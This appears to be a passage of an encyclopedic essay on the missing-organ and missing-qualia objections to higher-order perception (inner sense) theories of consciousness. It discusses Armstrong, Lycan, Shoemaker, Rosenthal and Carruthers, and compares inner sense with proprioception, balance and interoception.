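# The missing-organ and missing-qualia objections to higher-order perception theories of consciousness

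## Higher-order perception theory and the comparison with the senses

Higher-order perception theory holds that a mental state is conscious because its subject has a perception-like representation of it. For example, a person consciously sees a rose when she sees the rose and also in some way perceives her own seeing. Philosophers call the supposed faculty for perceiving one's own mental states "inner sense". John Locke described such a faculty in 1690, and David Armstrong and William Lycan built theories of consciousness on it in the second half of the twentieth century. Much of the dispute over their theories concerns how closely inner sense would have to resemble sight, hearing and the other senses.

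The word "conscious" has several uses. An animal is conscious when it is awake, and a mouse is conscious of a cat when it perceives the cat. Higher-order theories concern a different use, and try to explain why one perception or desire is conscious and another is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, the hardest thing to explain is phenomenal consciousness, which belongs to states that there is something it is like to be in, such as feeling pain or smelling a rose.

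### The absent-minded driver and the awareness principle

Drivers on long, monotonous roads sometimes "come to" and realise that they were unaware of the last several miles. In *The Nature of Mind* (1981; passage reproduced in Futility Closet, 2019), Armstrong points out that such a driver must have seen the road, since otherwise the car would be in a ditch. But the driver was not aware of his own seeing: "He perceives the road, but he does not perceive his perceiving". His seeing is a first-order state, a mental state about the world or the body. Armstrong's example suggests that first-order states can guide behaviour such as steering without being conscious, and that they become conscious when their subject becomes aware of them.

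The driver example is weak because his seeing may have been conscious the whole time, at the edge of his attention or forgotten within moments. A speaker in the Gifford Lectures complains that opponents of dualism invoke it "far too lightly". Higher-order theorists therefore also cite clinical cases. In blindsight, damage to the primary visual cortex leaves a person apparently blind in part of the visual field, yet the person can guess with remarkable accuracy whether an X or an O is there, and can reach for objects there with about 80 per cent or more of normal accuracy. D.F., a patient with damage to both temporal lobes, did no better than chance at identifying the orientation of a letter-box, but she posted letters through a similar slot almost normally. Forgetting is a poor explanation of these cases because the failures occur during the test.

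These cases show at most that perception can guide action unconsciously. First-order theorists deny the further claim that a perception is conscious because the subject is aware of it. Fred Dretske counts the unconscious states as belief-like states that are too coarse to be perceptions. Robert Kirk accepts that they are perceptions and explains the difference by saying that conscious perceptions are available to belief and thought, while unconscious ones are available to guide movement.

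Higher-order theorists start from a principle that many people find nearly obvious, that a mental state is conscious only if the person who has it is aware, in some way, of having it. This is called the Transitivity Principle, or more plainly the awareness principle. Much of its appeal comes from states the subject is wholly unaware of, such as subliminal perceptions, which seem plainly unconscious. Its defenders add that the awareness must come without conscious inference. For example, a patient may conclude from a session with his psychiatrist that he wants to kill his boss. He is then aware of the desire only as he might be aware of someone else's, and he may not feel it at all.

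Lycan turned the principle into a short argument in 2001, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* sets out in five steps. A conscious state is a mental state whose subject is aware of being in it. The "of" here expresses intentionality, meaning that the awareness is about the state. A state is about something only if it represents that thing. So awareness of a mental state is a representation of that state, and a conscious state is one that another of the subject's mental states represents. The argument depends most on the second step, which Lycan gave up in a 2014 paper with Wesley Sauret after concluding that attention can make a person aware of a state without representing it.

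### Inner sense in Locke, Armstrong and Lycan

Lycan's argument leaves open what kind of representation the awareness is. Locke had already compared it to sensing, though he was asking where ideas come from and had no theory of unconscious states. He thought we get the ideas of thinking, doubting and willing when the mind notices its own operations. In a passage from his *Essay*, reprinted in the MIT seminar handout *The Inner Sense Theory* (2015), he grants that this source of ideas has nothing to do with external objects, but thinks it is similar enough to sensation to be called "internal sense".

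In *Introspection*, a chapter of *A Materialist Theory of the Mind*, Armstrong (1968) fitted the idea into a theory on which mental states are brain states. Awareness of one's mental states is then a process in which the brain scans itself. The scanning state must be different from the state it scans, because a mental state can no more be aware of itself "than a man can eat himself up". A further state may scan the scanning state, but the series ends with a state that is not itself scanned, so there is no infinite regress.

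Armstrong also uses the comparison with perception to explain the unconscious. He thinks conscious mental states are like the things around us that we perceive, and unconscious ones are like the things we miss. Some states fall in between, and the subject barely notices them. Inner sense can also be wrong, so a man may mistake his fear for anger, much as a walker may mistake a bush for a bear.

In Armstrong's view, inner sense lets people keep track of their own mental activity so that they can tell what to do next. Someone doing a sum in his head, for example, has to know which stage he has reached. This requires far less than deliberate self-scrutiny, which Armstrong distinguishes from the relatively "reflex" awareness that people usually have of their own states. It does not require language either, since he finds it plausible that animals and young children are aware of their pains, although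 they cannot report them.

Armstrong uses "perception" in a minimal sense. Stoljar, in *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, summarises his view as being that to perceive is to get beliefs about one's immediate surroundings. Armstrong describes introspection similarly, as getting information or misinformation about the current state of one's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a more demanding version as the most popular, and associates it with Lycan as well as Armstrong. In this version, inner sense scans a person's perceptions and produces higher-order representations as fine-grained as the perceptions themselves. An unscanned perception of a tomato has the content *red*. Once inner sense scans it, the person also has a representation with the content *seems red*, or *experience of red*, which someone with blindsight lacks. The missing-qualia objection is stronger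 against this version, because a fine-grained, perception-like representation gives more reason to expect special sensory qualities than a mere flow of information does.

David Rosenthal, the best-known defender of the rival higher-order thought theory, accepts the awareness principle but takes the awareness to be a thought. On his view, a state is conscious when its subject has a suitable thought about being in it, and thoughts, unlike the perceptions of inner sense, consist of concepts. This higher-order thought is usually unconscious, so the series stops at the second level. When a third-order thought makes it conscious, the person is introspecting. Few people expect a thought to come from a sense organ or to have a colour or a pitch, so neither objection troubles Rosenthal, who uses the absence of extra sensory qualities to argue for thoughts over perceptions. Perception theorists have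 a different advantage, because if people have fine-grained perceptions of their own experiences, they can learn to recognise an experience directly, as they learn to recognise a colour, without relying on other beliefs about the mind.

### Why pain is a first-order sense

The word "inner" in "inner sense" is misleading. Pain and internal touch are directed inside the body, but they are not what Locke, Armstrong and Lycan had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "higher-order-sense theory" would be the stricter name. Whether a state is first-order or higher-order depends on what it is about, not on where that thing is. A toothache is about a tooth, or damage to it, just as seeing a rose is about the rose, so both are first-order states. Awareness of having a toothache is about the toothache, so it is higher-order. On the theory, inner sense must scan the outputs of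 the pain system, as it does those of the eyes, before the pain is conscious.

Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* follows this division, discussing bodily sensations, which he analyses as perceptions of the body, in one chapter and introspection in the next. The division means nerve endings that respond to tissue damage or muscle stretch cannot be the organ of inner sense, since they detect the condition of tissue and muscle, not mental states.

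Even so, Armstrong modeled inner sense on bodily perception rather than sight. One reason was that both are private, since each person feels only his own body from the inside and is directly aware only of his own mind. Armstrong regarded both limits as empirical accidents. He could imagine feeling the state of another person's body, and he thought that people who talk of telepathy often mean direct perception of another person's mind.

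### Shoemaker's eight features of perception

Sydney Shoemaker, a philosopher at Cornell University, drew up the list of features of the senses that most of the later debate uses to judge whether inner sense is like a sense. The list comes from three lectures, published in 1994 and reprinted in 1996, on the ordinary self-knowledge that people express by saying "It itches" or "I'm bored". Shoemaker (1996), in *Self-knowledge and "inner sense." Lecture I*, explains that a perceptual account of this knowledge is tempting because the most satisfying answer to how a person knows something is that she saw it. Knowing that one itches differs from the itch's being conscious, but Armstrong uses a single faculty to explain both, so if that faculty is nothing like a sense, perception can't serve as the model for his theory of consciousness.

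Kimble, in *Inner Sense and the Broad Perceptual Model* (2013), and MIT's handout both set out the eight features. In plain words, with an example of each, they are these:

1. The perceiver uses a sense organ, which she can to some extent control at will. To read a clock, she turns her eyes towards it.
2. She has a sense experience distinct both from the thing she perceives and from any belief she forms about it. A round coin looks elliptical from one side, even to someone who knows that it is round.
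3. She learns facts by perceiving the objects that figure in them. She learns that the glass is on the table by seeing the glass.
4. She gets information that lets her tell an object apart from others and recognise it again. She picks out her suitcase at the airport by its colour and shape.
5. She perceives how things stand to one another by perceiving what each is like in itself. She sees that one book is taller than another by seeing the height of each.
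6. She can shift her attention, and so learn more about one thing, without changing what she perceives. With a bowl of fruit in view, she can attend to the pear and then to the grapes.
7. The thing she perceives causes her belief, by a mechanism that normally produces true beliefs. A ringing telephone makes her believe that the telephone is ringing.
8. The thing she perceives exists whether or not anyone perceives it, and whether or not anyone has the means to do so. The tree outside would be there if nobody had eyes.

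The two objections rest on features 1 and 2. Feature 1 requires a part of the body that meets two conditions, which Armstrong also set in 1968. Stimulating the part must cause a characteristic range of perceptions, and the perceiver must be able to alter it at will to perceive different things. Eyes meet both conditions, but nobody has found a part of the body that people can direct at their own beliefs.

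Feature 2 requires an appearance in addition to the thing that appears. *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (University of Notre Dame, 2004) quotes Shoemaker as saying that nobody thinks a person with a headache has a second sensation, through which the headache appears to her in a particular way. The guide agrees that a second layer of appearances would be odd but asks what the argument against it is, since no obvious regress follows from it.

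Kimble reports general agreement that introspection lacks both features. Shoemaker did not build much on them and moved on quickly to features 3 to 6. One possible reason he spent so little time on the organ, found in the Notre Dame guide, is that it is not obvious why someone with a broadly perceptual view of self-knowledge should expect introspection to share that feature with the outer senses.

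### Two models of perception

Shoemaker's main arguments concern two models of perception. On the object perception model, which he drew mainly from sight, a person perceives objects first and learns facts through them. Features 3 to 6 belong to this model, and Shoemaker argues that introspection has none of them. A person does not identify herself by her features when she notices that she is hungry. She also does not learn what a belief is about by first inspecting what the belief is like in itself, as feature 5 would require. Shoemaker adds that if beliefs were inner objects of perception, a person should be able to pick one out and mistake its content for another, and he thinks this never happens. MIT's handout includes the natural doubt that someone might confuse a belief about Utrecht with a belief about Leiden, or dependence with love. For sensations, Shoemaker relies partly on an exercise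 in which a person shifts attention between her two hands.

The broad perceptual model leaves out the inner objects. Shoemaker (1996), in *Self-knowledge and "inner sense." Lecture II*, contrasts it with a view he calls Cartesian, on which every mental state by its nature reveals itself to the person who has it. Defenders of the broad model reply that mental states are logically as independent of introspection as trees and tables are of sight, so a person could have a mental state with no means of knowing about it.

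The force of the two objections depends on what else the broad model includes, and commentators disagree about this. For Kimble, features 7 and 8, causation and independence, in a sense define the model. The Notre Dame guide adds features 1 and 2, which commit anyone who holds the model to an organ and to appearances. The absence of either would then refute the model, whereas on Kimble's reading it needs neither. Shoemaker's own summary favours Kimble. In the third lecture, *The phenomenal character of experience*, Shoemaker (1994) says the model's key tenet is that what a person perceives exists independently of her perceiving it and of the possibility of her perceiving it. He doesn't mention an organ or sense experience there.

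His main argument against the broad model starts from that tenet. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), another handout from the same seminar, states it in three steps: introspection is a quasi-perceptual faculty only if self-blindness is conceivable; self-blindness is not conceivable; so introspection is not a quasi-perceptual faculty. A self-blind person would have normal intelligence, rationality and concepts, but could learn of his own attitudes only from his behaviour, as an observer could. Shoemaker imagines such a man, George. Because George is rational, he would say and do whatever a person with ordinary self-knowledge would. His behaviour would therefore never show that he lacked self-knowledge, and Shoemaker concludes that it is absurd to say that he lacks it.

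The handout also contains several replies. One is that George, who by hypothesis uses only evidence open to everybody, seems to know his own mind as well as anyone, so ordinary self-knowledge might not need special access. A defender of inner sense could also grant that no fully rational person is self-blind, and explain this by saying that rationality breaks down whenever self-knowledge does.

Shoemaker's argument from self-blindness is separate from the missing-organ and missing-qualia objections. Even if anatomists discovered an organ of inner sense, or introspection turned out to have sensory qualities, he could still argue that self-blindness is inconceivable. Refuting his argument also would not show that inner sense has an organ or that introspection has sensory qualities.

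The missing-organ objection is that awareness of one's own states is not perception because no sense organ produces it. The missing-qualia objection is that this awareness is not perception because it has no sensory qualities of its own, like the colours of vision or the pitch of hearing. This second objection is a more specific form of the complaint about feature 2, since it concerns what the missing appearances would have been like. Each objection needs the further premise that nothing without the feature in question can be a form of perception. Shoemaker offered his eight features as a description of stereotypical perception, and a stereotype can have exceptions. Both objections therefore raise the question of how many features inner sense must share with the outer senses to count as perception.

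## Whether inner sense needs an organ

Rosenthal uses the missing-organ objection as a step in his case for higher-order thoughts. Giustina and Kriegel, in *Two Kinds of Introspection*, explain the step with the example of a woman who has a conscious desire for pistachio gelato. Rosenthal argues by elimination that her awareness of this desire is a thought. It is not another desire, because people are often in conscious states that they wish they were not in. He thinks it is not a perception either, because sense organs produce perceptions and there is no organ of inner awareness. Butler, in *Poking out the inner eye*, similarly objects that no one can identify a bodily faculty of introspection.

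The objection has two premises:

1. Every sense works through an organ.
2. No organ has mental states as its objects.

It follows that awareness of one's own mental states is not a sense, provided that "organ" means the same thing in both premises. The word has at least three relevant meanings. An organ may be a visible body part, such as an eye or a tongue. It may be a transducer, a receptor that turns energy from outside the nervous system, such as light or pressure, into neural signals. Or it may be a functional organ, a mechanism that counts as an organ because its function is to gather information about some domain, whatever its anatomy.

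### Visible body parts

If organs are visible body parts, the second premise, that inner sense has no organ, is true, since nobody has found one for sensing beliefs and experiences. But the first premise, that every sense has an organ, is then false. Touch has no clearly bounded organ, and some senses of the body's own condition, such as the sense of where one's limbs are, have no organ anyone could point to.

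Biologists cannot tell from looks alone whether a body part is a sense organ, even when the part is conspicuous. The star-nosed mole has a ring of fleshy rays around its nostrils. One earlier hypothesis was that the rays detect electricity, and another was that they detect chemicals. Keeley (2013) explains in *Nonhuman senses* that biologists had to establish that the star is a sense organ at all, and then that it works by touch. They could do this only by finding out what the star responds to, which is what the transducer reading concerns, and what information the mole gets from it, which is what the functional reading concerns.

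### Transducers

The first premise is more plausible if organs are transducers. Receptors in the eye respond to light, receptors in the ear to vibration, and receptors in the nose and tongue to chemicals. Touch fits too, although the skin responds to several kinds of energy. The second premise also seems true, since no known receptor turns beliefs or experiences into neural signals. The objection is strongest on this reading, because both premises are true of the senses people usually list.

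Even so, some cases are doubtful. In *The Individuation of the Senses*, Matthen asks whether to count the perception of time and the sense of number among the senses. No receptor responds to duration or number as such, and people judge both from what they see, hear and feel. If these are senses, then some senses have no transducer of their own. A critic of inner sense may deny that they are senses, but needs a reason other than their lack of a transducer, since relying on that lack would assume the premise in dispute.

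A more serious problem is that the first premise has to cover every possible sense, because inner sense would be unlike the familiar ones. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, warned against this kind of generalisation. In *The Powers we have by means of our External senses*, he imagines a man who has only ever seen through a small hole. The man might conclude that nobody can see without one, but he needs the hole only because something blocks his view in every other direction. Reid thought that the person does the seeing and that the eye itself is only an instrument.

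The familiar senses need transducers because the brain cannot use light, vibration or pressure until receptors in the eye, ear and skin convert them into neural signals. If mental states are brain states, as Armstrong holds, a monitor of mental states would need no transducer, because its inputs are already neural signals and ordinary connections between nerve cells can deliver them. The monitor would also need nothing like eye muscles. People move their eyes to bring them into the right relation to an object, but a monitor with a permanent connection to its objects is always in that relation.

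So on the transducer reading, both premises are true only if the first is limited to senses that detect things outside the nervous system. The first premise then does not apply to a sense that detects things inside the nervous system. This reply does depend on materialism. Someone who thinks mental states are not physical would still have to explain how a mechanism in the brain could detect them.

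Theorists of perception have not always treated the organ as decisive. Gray's *On the Nature of the Senses* (2012) discusses four criteria that the philosopher H. P. Grice proposed in 1962 for telling one sense from another: the properties a sense detects, the character of its experiences, the physical features of its stimuli, and its organ. Grice suggested that any one of them might settle whether an unfamiliar sense is a new one. Inner sense does well on the first criterion, since no other sense detects experiences and beliefs. It does badly on the second, the character of its experiences, which is the point of the missing-qualia objection. But Grice's criteria are for telling senses apart, and a faculty could meet one of them without being a sense.

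### The functional-organ reply

If organs are functional organs, the first premise is true and nearly trivial, because any sense needs some mechanism to gather information. The dispute is then entirely about the second premise. Inner-sense theorists think the brain contains a mechanism for gathering information about mental states, and failing to find an anatomical organ resembling an eye does not refute that view.

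Armstrong's scanning process fits the definition of a functional organ, since its function is to keep track of the person's own mental activity.

Lycan is more specific about the mechanism, defining consciousness in 1997 as "the functioning of internal attention mechanisms directed upon lower-order psychological states and events" (quoted on a University of Hong Kong teaching page). By attention mechanisms he means devices whose job is to pass on or coordinate information about what is going on in the mind. On this view, a footballer who bruises her shin may have the pain throughout the match but notice it only afterwards, when such a mechanism is directed at it.

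Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich describe a simpler mechanism in their book *Mindreading* (2003), in a passage reprinted in MIT's handout on inner sense. They propose a Monitoring Mechanism that works on the "Belief Box", their label for whatever store in the mind holds a person's beliefs. Suppose a man believes that the bank shuts at five. The mechanism copies this representation from the Belief Box, puts the copy into the frame *I believe that ...*, and places the result back in the Belief Box. The man now believes that he believes that the bank shuts at five. Nichols and Stich say that such a mechanism "would be trivial to implement", and that it or a parallel one could deal with desires, intentions and imaginings. It needs no transducer, since it starts from a representation that the mind already has.

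These proposals describe what the brain might do, and only evidence such as experiments on the prefrontal cortex can show whether it does. But the objection requires that no such mechanism exists. Giustina and Kriegel report that Rosenthal infers this indirectly, from the lack of distinctive sensory qualities in our awareness of our conscious states. If that is his evidence, the missing-organ objection is not an independent argument, because its second premise depends on the missing-qualia objection.

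### Whether the functional reading is too cheap

The functional reading may make inner sense too easy to defend. On the usual version of Rosenthal's theory, a conscious desire for gelato causes the thought that one has this desire, without any conscious inference. Some mechanism in the brain must produce that thought, and the mechanism's function seems to be to supply information about the person's mental states. The mechanism would then count as a functional organ with mental states as its objects, even though Rosenthal denies that thinking about a desire is a way of perceiving it.

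Nichols and Stich's mechanism is the simplest example of a functional organ for detecting mental states, but it produces thoughts rather than perceptions. Its output *I believe that the bank shuts at five* consists of concepts and is one of the person's beliefs, which makes it a higher-order thought.

A functional organ also adds little to the reliable causal mechanism that Shoemaker's feature 7 already requires. The missing-organ objection does not affect Kimble's version of the broad perceptual model, which needs only features 7 and 8. But this version leaves open how perceiving a desire differs from having a true thought about it.

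Armstrong could accept this result, since a mechanism that supplies beliefs about one's mind counts as perception in his minimal sense. His disagreement with Rosenthal would then be much smaller, and the missing-organ objection would matter less to both.

The two theories really differ only if the organ's output has to meet a further requirement. The natural one is that the output be fine-grained, with more detail than the person's concepts can capture. Some evidence suggests that people are aware of their experiences in this way. In *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*, Carruthers considers someone who thinks, "Here is that experience again." She seems to think this because she is aware of the experience. He argues that if she had only a higher-order thought, she would be like a person who keeps judging that something is red without seeing any colour.

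Giustina and Kriegel imagine Sacha, a man who could not taste anything until doctors cured him. The first thing he tastes is pistachio gelato. He can attend to this experience, but he has no earlier experience of taste to group it with, so Giustina and Kriegel conclude that his awareness of it is not a thought. A critic could reply that Sacha attends to the flavour of the gelato and not to his experience of it. The argument is stronger for emotions. Someone may learn what danger is by attending to dangerous things, but Giustina and Kriegel doubt that she could learn what fear is without attending to her own fear.

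Even writers on inner sense disagree about the requirement. Charles Siewert complains in *Consciousness Neglect and Inner Sense* (2001) that Lycan has not explained non-conceptual higher-order representation clearly enough to justify the claim that people have it. Eric Lormand defends inner perception but limits it to states that there is something it is like to have. In *Philosophy Research Papers on Consciousness*, he excludes beliefs and other attitudes, even when they are conscious in some other sense, so on his view Nichols and Stich's mechanism would not count as an organ of inner perception.

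Requiring fine-grained output is a good answer to the objection that the functional reading is too easy to satisfy. But the organ must then do much more than copy a sentence, which exposes the theory to objections about the resources such an organ would need.

### The complexity of the scanner

Peter Carruthers argued in 2000 that an inner scanner would be almost as complex as the visual system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reasoning. To perceive her own experience of a garden, a person would need a second set of representations that captured the experience in all its detail. The scanner producing them would be a physical device, so it could respond only to physical events. It would have to work out the content of an experience from the neural activity that realises it, as the visual system works out the colours and shapes of surfaces from the light they reflect.

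The last step is the weakest. Carruthers defends it in *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)* by saying that it is hard to see how a scanner could detect experiences as such, or simply reuse their content. But Nichols and Stich's mechanism does reuse content, at least for beliefs. Other systems in the brain also use the results of vision without a second visual system to interpret them. When someone sees a cup and decides to pick it up, her planning depends on what she sees, even though its only input, like a scanner's, is neural activity.

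Much of the visual system's work is turning changing patterns of light on two retinas into a stable scene of solid objects. A scanner that received the finished result would not have to repeat this work. It would still need the capacity to carry a great deal of detail, but carrying detail is easier than working it out from light. Carruthers's comparison with the visual system therefore seems exaggerated.

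The more of a scene is conscious at once, the more detail the scanner must carry. Higher-order thought theory faces a similar problem. Someone looking down on a city from a tower seems to be conscious of trees, roads, buildings and moving cars all at once, and on Rosenthal's theory she would need either a huge number of higher-order thoughts or a few extremely complicated ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the best reply may be Daniel Dennett's view that consciousness is fragmented. On that view, the scene becomes conscious piece by piece as she attends to it, and she has the illusion of seeing everything in detail because she finds detail wherever she looks. Experiments on change blindness give this view some support, since people often miss sizeable changes in a picture in front of them.

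Lycan can give the same reply, because he takes inner sense to be a set of attention mechanisms, which need not scan everything at once. The scanner's task is then smaller but still large, since a person who attends to one Van Gogh painting may be conscious of more colours and textures than she could describe.

### The demand for an evolutionary story

Carruthers's second argument is about evolution. Building and maintaining brain tissue takes a lot of energy, so an organ of inner sense should have some benefit that explains why it evolved. In *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*, Carruthers says that nobody has found one. He claims that each proposed function either does not require inner sense or presupposes a faculty for higher-order thought, which could perform the function by itself.

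In Armstrong's example of mental arithmetic, the person doing the sum may only need to remember the last figure and the next step to know which stage she has reached. Those memories are about numbers, not about her own mind.

The most plausible suggestion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that inner sense evolved because it helped our ancestors think about each other's mental states, and so predict and manipulate what others did. Someone who can notice her own fear might use that awareness to guess how a rival will react. But anyone who thinks about a rival's fear already has a faculty for thinking about mental states. Evolution might have connected that faculty directly to her perceptions and emotions, without a separate organ of inner sense in between.

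A better candidate for the function of inner sense is checking one's own perceptions. In poor light, an animal that could detect that its view of a predator was unreliable might wait or look again. Higher-order thought theorists claim a similar advantage for their theory, since a creature that can think about its experiences can learn when not to trust them. However, an animal might be able to register that its perception is poor without having any thoughts about perception as such. If so, inner sense would have a function that does not presuppose higher-order thought. Research on metacognition bears on whether animals do this.

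The evolutionary argument is also only as strong as the argument that the organ would have to be complex. A monitor that used few resources would not need a large benefit to evolve. Consciousness itself also lacks an agreed evolutionary explanation, and some researchers suspect that it has no function and is a by-product of complex brains. The lack of an explanation for inner sense is a reason to look for its function, but it is weak evidence that no organ exists.

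### When red seems orange

Scott Sturgeon's objection, also from 2000, starts from the fact that sense organs can malfunction. The eyes sometimes mislead people about colour, so an organ of inner sense should sometimes mislead them about their experiences. Suppose a woman looks at a red wall and sees it as red, but her inner sense represents her experience as one of seeing orange. She will say without hesitation that the wall is red, but if asked how it looks to her, she will say that it seems orange. People sometimes give such answers when they know that the lighting is odd, but she would not be relying on any such knowledge.

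Carruthers says nothing like this ever seems to happen. He adds a version modelled on hallucination, in which the woman's inner sense produces *seems orange* while she sees nothing coloured. She would say that she sees nothing coloured but is having an experience that seems orange, and he finds this combination barely coherent.

The functional-organ reply does not avoid this problem, since any mechanism can break down. Armstrong would accept that such errors are possible, because he already thinks that a man can mistake his fear for anger. He has to reject the intuition that anyone who thinks she is having a certain experience must be having it, but he need not think that people are generally poor judges of their own minds. Kidd (2014), in *The idols of inner-sense*, argues against treating inner sense as either infallible or utterly fallible.

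Armstrong and Lycan still have to explain why nobody seems to make this error. One possible reason is that inner sense has fewer ways to go wrong. Many errors about colour come from lighting, distance or haze, and none of these lies between an experience and a monitor in the same brain.

Some faults would also be impossible to notice. Suppose the woman's inner sense has always responded to experiences of red with the state that other people's inner sense produces for orange. She would have learned to describe that state as "seeming red". On theories that tie a representation's content to its normal cause, the state would mean *seems red* in her case. Only a fault that began later in life would make her give the two odd answers.

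Even a fault that develops later might go undetected. Roche, in *A Difficulty for Testing the Inner Sense Theory of Introspection*, argues that damage to inner sense is hard to test for because people confabulate, or sincerely make up accounts of their own mental states. MIT's handout raises a related worry that someone without inner sense could still describe her own mind by using the methods she uses to understand other people. She might infer that the wall seems red to her from the fact that it is red.

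Schizophrenia may be an actual case of damage. The handout lists it as possible evidence from Nichols and Stich, because it seems to impair people's ability to detect their own mental states but not their understanding of other people's. This would support a separate monitoring mechanism, although it does not involve anyone who sees red and reports that it seems orange. It is also unclear why the failure would show in schizophrenia if people can so easily cover up failures of inner sense.

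Sturgeon's argument is the most troublesome of the three because it gives a specific prediction, and apparently nobody has met a case that fits it. But higher-order thought theory has a similar problem, since a thought about an experience can also be wrong. Rosenthal accepts this consequence in an extreme form. He seems to hold that someone with a suitable thought that she is seeing red has a conscious experience of red, even if she has no first-order perception at all. An inner-sense theorist could similarly say that the woman's conscious experience is of orange because her inner sense represents it that way. This would identify which experience is conscious but would not explain why nobody gives her pair of answers.

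### Alternatives to an inner organ

Carruthers's own theory avoids these difficulties by giving up the organ and keeping the perception-like representations. He relies on consumer semantics, the view that what a state represents depends partly on what other systems in the mind can do with it. A visual state with the content *red* is available to systems that recognise objects and plan actions. In people it is also available to a system that can think about experiences and understands the difference between how things are and how they seem. Carruthers argues that this availability gives the same state a second content, *seems red*. This requires no inner scanner, so there is nothing extra whose evolution needs explaining. The two contents cannot conflict as they do in Sturgeon's example, because they belong to one state and the second depends on the first.

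On this theory a person has perception-like representations of her experiences although she has no inner sense. Carruthers can therefore accept both premises of the missing-organ objection, and its conclusion, without giving up higher-order perception. A drawback is that the theory limits phenomenal consciousness to creatures capable of higher-order thought, which he takes to be humans and perhaps the other great apes. Lycan thought it an advantage of inner sense that it made consciousness more likely to be widespread among animals. Carruthers also has to explain how the mere availability of a visual state to another system could change what it is like to see red. His answer, which depends entirely on consumer semantics, is that the state has its second content as soon as it becomes available, before the person has any thought about it.

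Lycan, by contrast, kept the mechanism but gave up the idea that it represents mental states. His 1997 definition treated attention to a mental state as a way of monitoring it. In 2014, he and Sauret argued that some form of attention to a first-order state may be enough to explain why it is conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now sees little reason to think that the attention mechanism represents the state.

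Attention could strengthen a visual signal and make it available for memory and decisions without producing a further state with the content *seems red*. Similarly, a sound engineer can turn a knob to make the violin in a recording louder, though the knob's position does not describe the violin. *Introspective Attention, Part 2* offers a related account of introspection, in which attention selects part of what a person sees to guide what she does or believes. On this account, attention links vision to thought in the same way whether she forms a belief about a rose or about her experience of the rose, and she needs no inner perception between the experience and the belief.

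Lycan's withdrawal is not a concession to the missing-organ objection. An attention mechanism directed at mental states still fits his earlier description of a functional organ, and he still thinks that attention makes states conscious. He no longer infers from the existence of such a mechanism that it produces higher-order perceptions. But his new view makes the awareness principle harder to interpret, since a person must now count as aware of her experience even though none of her mental states represents it.

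## Proprioception and other bodily senses as comparison cases

Proprioception, the sense of the position and movement of one's own body, is the usual counterexample to the claim that every sense has an organ. A woman with her eyes shut can tell that her knees are bent, but she could not point to the part of her body she senses this with. Armstrong modelled inner sense on bodily perception partly for this reason. The comparison supports the inner-sense theory only if proprioception is a form of perception, which several philosophers deny.

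### How people sense where their limbs are

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* (2011) names three kinds of proprioceptive receptor. Muscle spindles respond to muscle stretch, Golgi tendon organs to tendon tension, and joint receptors to joint position. Skin receptors also contribute to proprioception.

Muscle spindles provide most of the information about position and movement at most joints. A spindle is a capsule a few millimetres long that lies alongside the ordinary muscle fibres, with nerve endings coiled round the thin fibres inside it. When the muscle lengthens, the spindle stretches too and its nerve endings fire faster. Golgi tendon organs, which are also tiny, lie where muscle meets tendon. They fire strongly when someone holds a heavy bag, even if her arm is still. Many joint receptors fire mainly when a joint is near the limit of its range. Skin receptors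 respond as the skin stretches over a bending joint, and their signals matter most in the fingers.

None of these signals is enough on its own to determine a limb's position. When the elbow bends, the triceps lengthens and the biceps shortens, and the brain uses both changes. It must also allow for its own commands, because motor nerves can tighten the fibres inside a spindle, which changes its firing even when the muscle's length stays the same. When experimenters vibrate the biceps tendon, the spindles fire as if the muscle were lengthening, and the person feels her arm move although she knows it is still.

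To locate the hand, the brain needs the lengths of the upper arm and forearm as well as the angle of each joint, and no receptor detects these lengths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, vision is the only sense that measures size directly and reliably, and blind people represent the size of their body parts less accurately than sighted people do. LER Magazine's *Proprioception* explains that to point out where a hidden finger is on a visible ruler, the brain also has to convert the finger's position relative to the body into a position in the space outside it.

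Vision can even change where people feel their hand to be. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand at the same time. Participants may feel that the rubber hand is theirs, and they judge their real hand to be closer to it than it is.

Proprioception has many receptors, but they are scattered through the body and do not form one visible organ. Its qualities are also hard to notice. Most people would struggle to say what a bent elbow feels like, except that it feels bent.

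### Balance and the internal state of the body

The vestibular sense, or sense of balance, does have an identifiable organ. Each inner ear contains three semicircular canals, which respond to movements of the head, and two otolith organs, which respond to gravity. Unlike the eyes, this organ can be aimed only by moving the whole head. The sense's qualities are fainter than its anatomy might suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* quotes Day and Fitzpatrick, who find "no overt, readily recognizable, localizable, conscious sensation" from it. People certainly notice dizziness, but whether ordinary balance has a feeling of its own is disputed, partly because the brain combines vestibular signals with sight and touch.

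Interoception is the sense of the body's physiological condition, and researchers disagree about what it includes. Charles Sherrington, who introduced the modern vocabulary in 1906, restricted it to the systems that keep the body's internal state stable, such as circulation, breathing and digestion. Bud Craig adds pain and pleasant touch. On either definition, the receptors vary widely. Some respond to stretching of the stomach or bladder, others to pressure in the arteries or oxygen in the blood. Many are in organs that have another main function, such as the stomach, and no single organ contains them all.

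Interoception can produce overwhelming felt qualities or none at all. Breathlessness is hard to ignore, but most people feel nothing when their blood pressure rises. A quality can also be vivid without having a specific location in the body. Armstrong distinguished local sensations, such as a pinprick in a fingertip, from feelings such as thirst and fatigue, which concern the body as a whole.

A sense can thus have a definite organ but very faint qualities, like balance, or strong qualities but no single organ, like hunger. This is awkward for Rosenthal, who infers from inner sense's lack of distinctive sensory qualities that it has no organ. By the same reasoning, someone whose balance is undisturbed might conclude that the inner ear contains no organ of balance.

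### Armstrong and Shoemaker on the missing organ

In *Introspection*, Armstrong denies that the receptors of proprioception are organs "in the fullest sense", because people have no direct control over how they work. A critic might answer that a person can swing her arm to feel more clearly where it is. But swinging the arm changes what she is sensing, whereas turning her eyes towards a clock doesn't move the clock.

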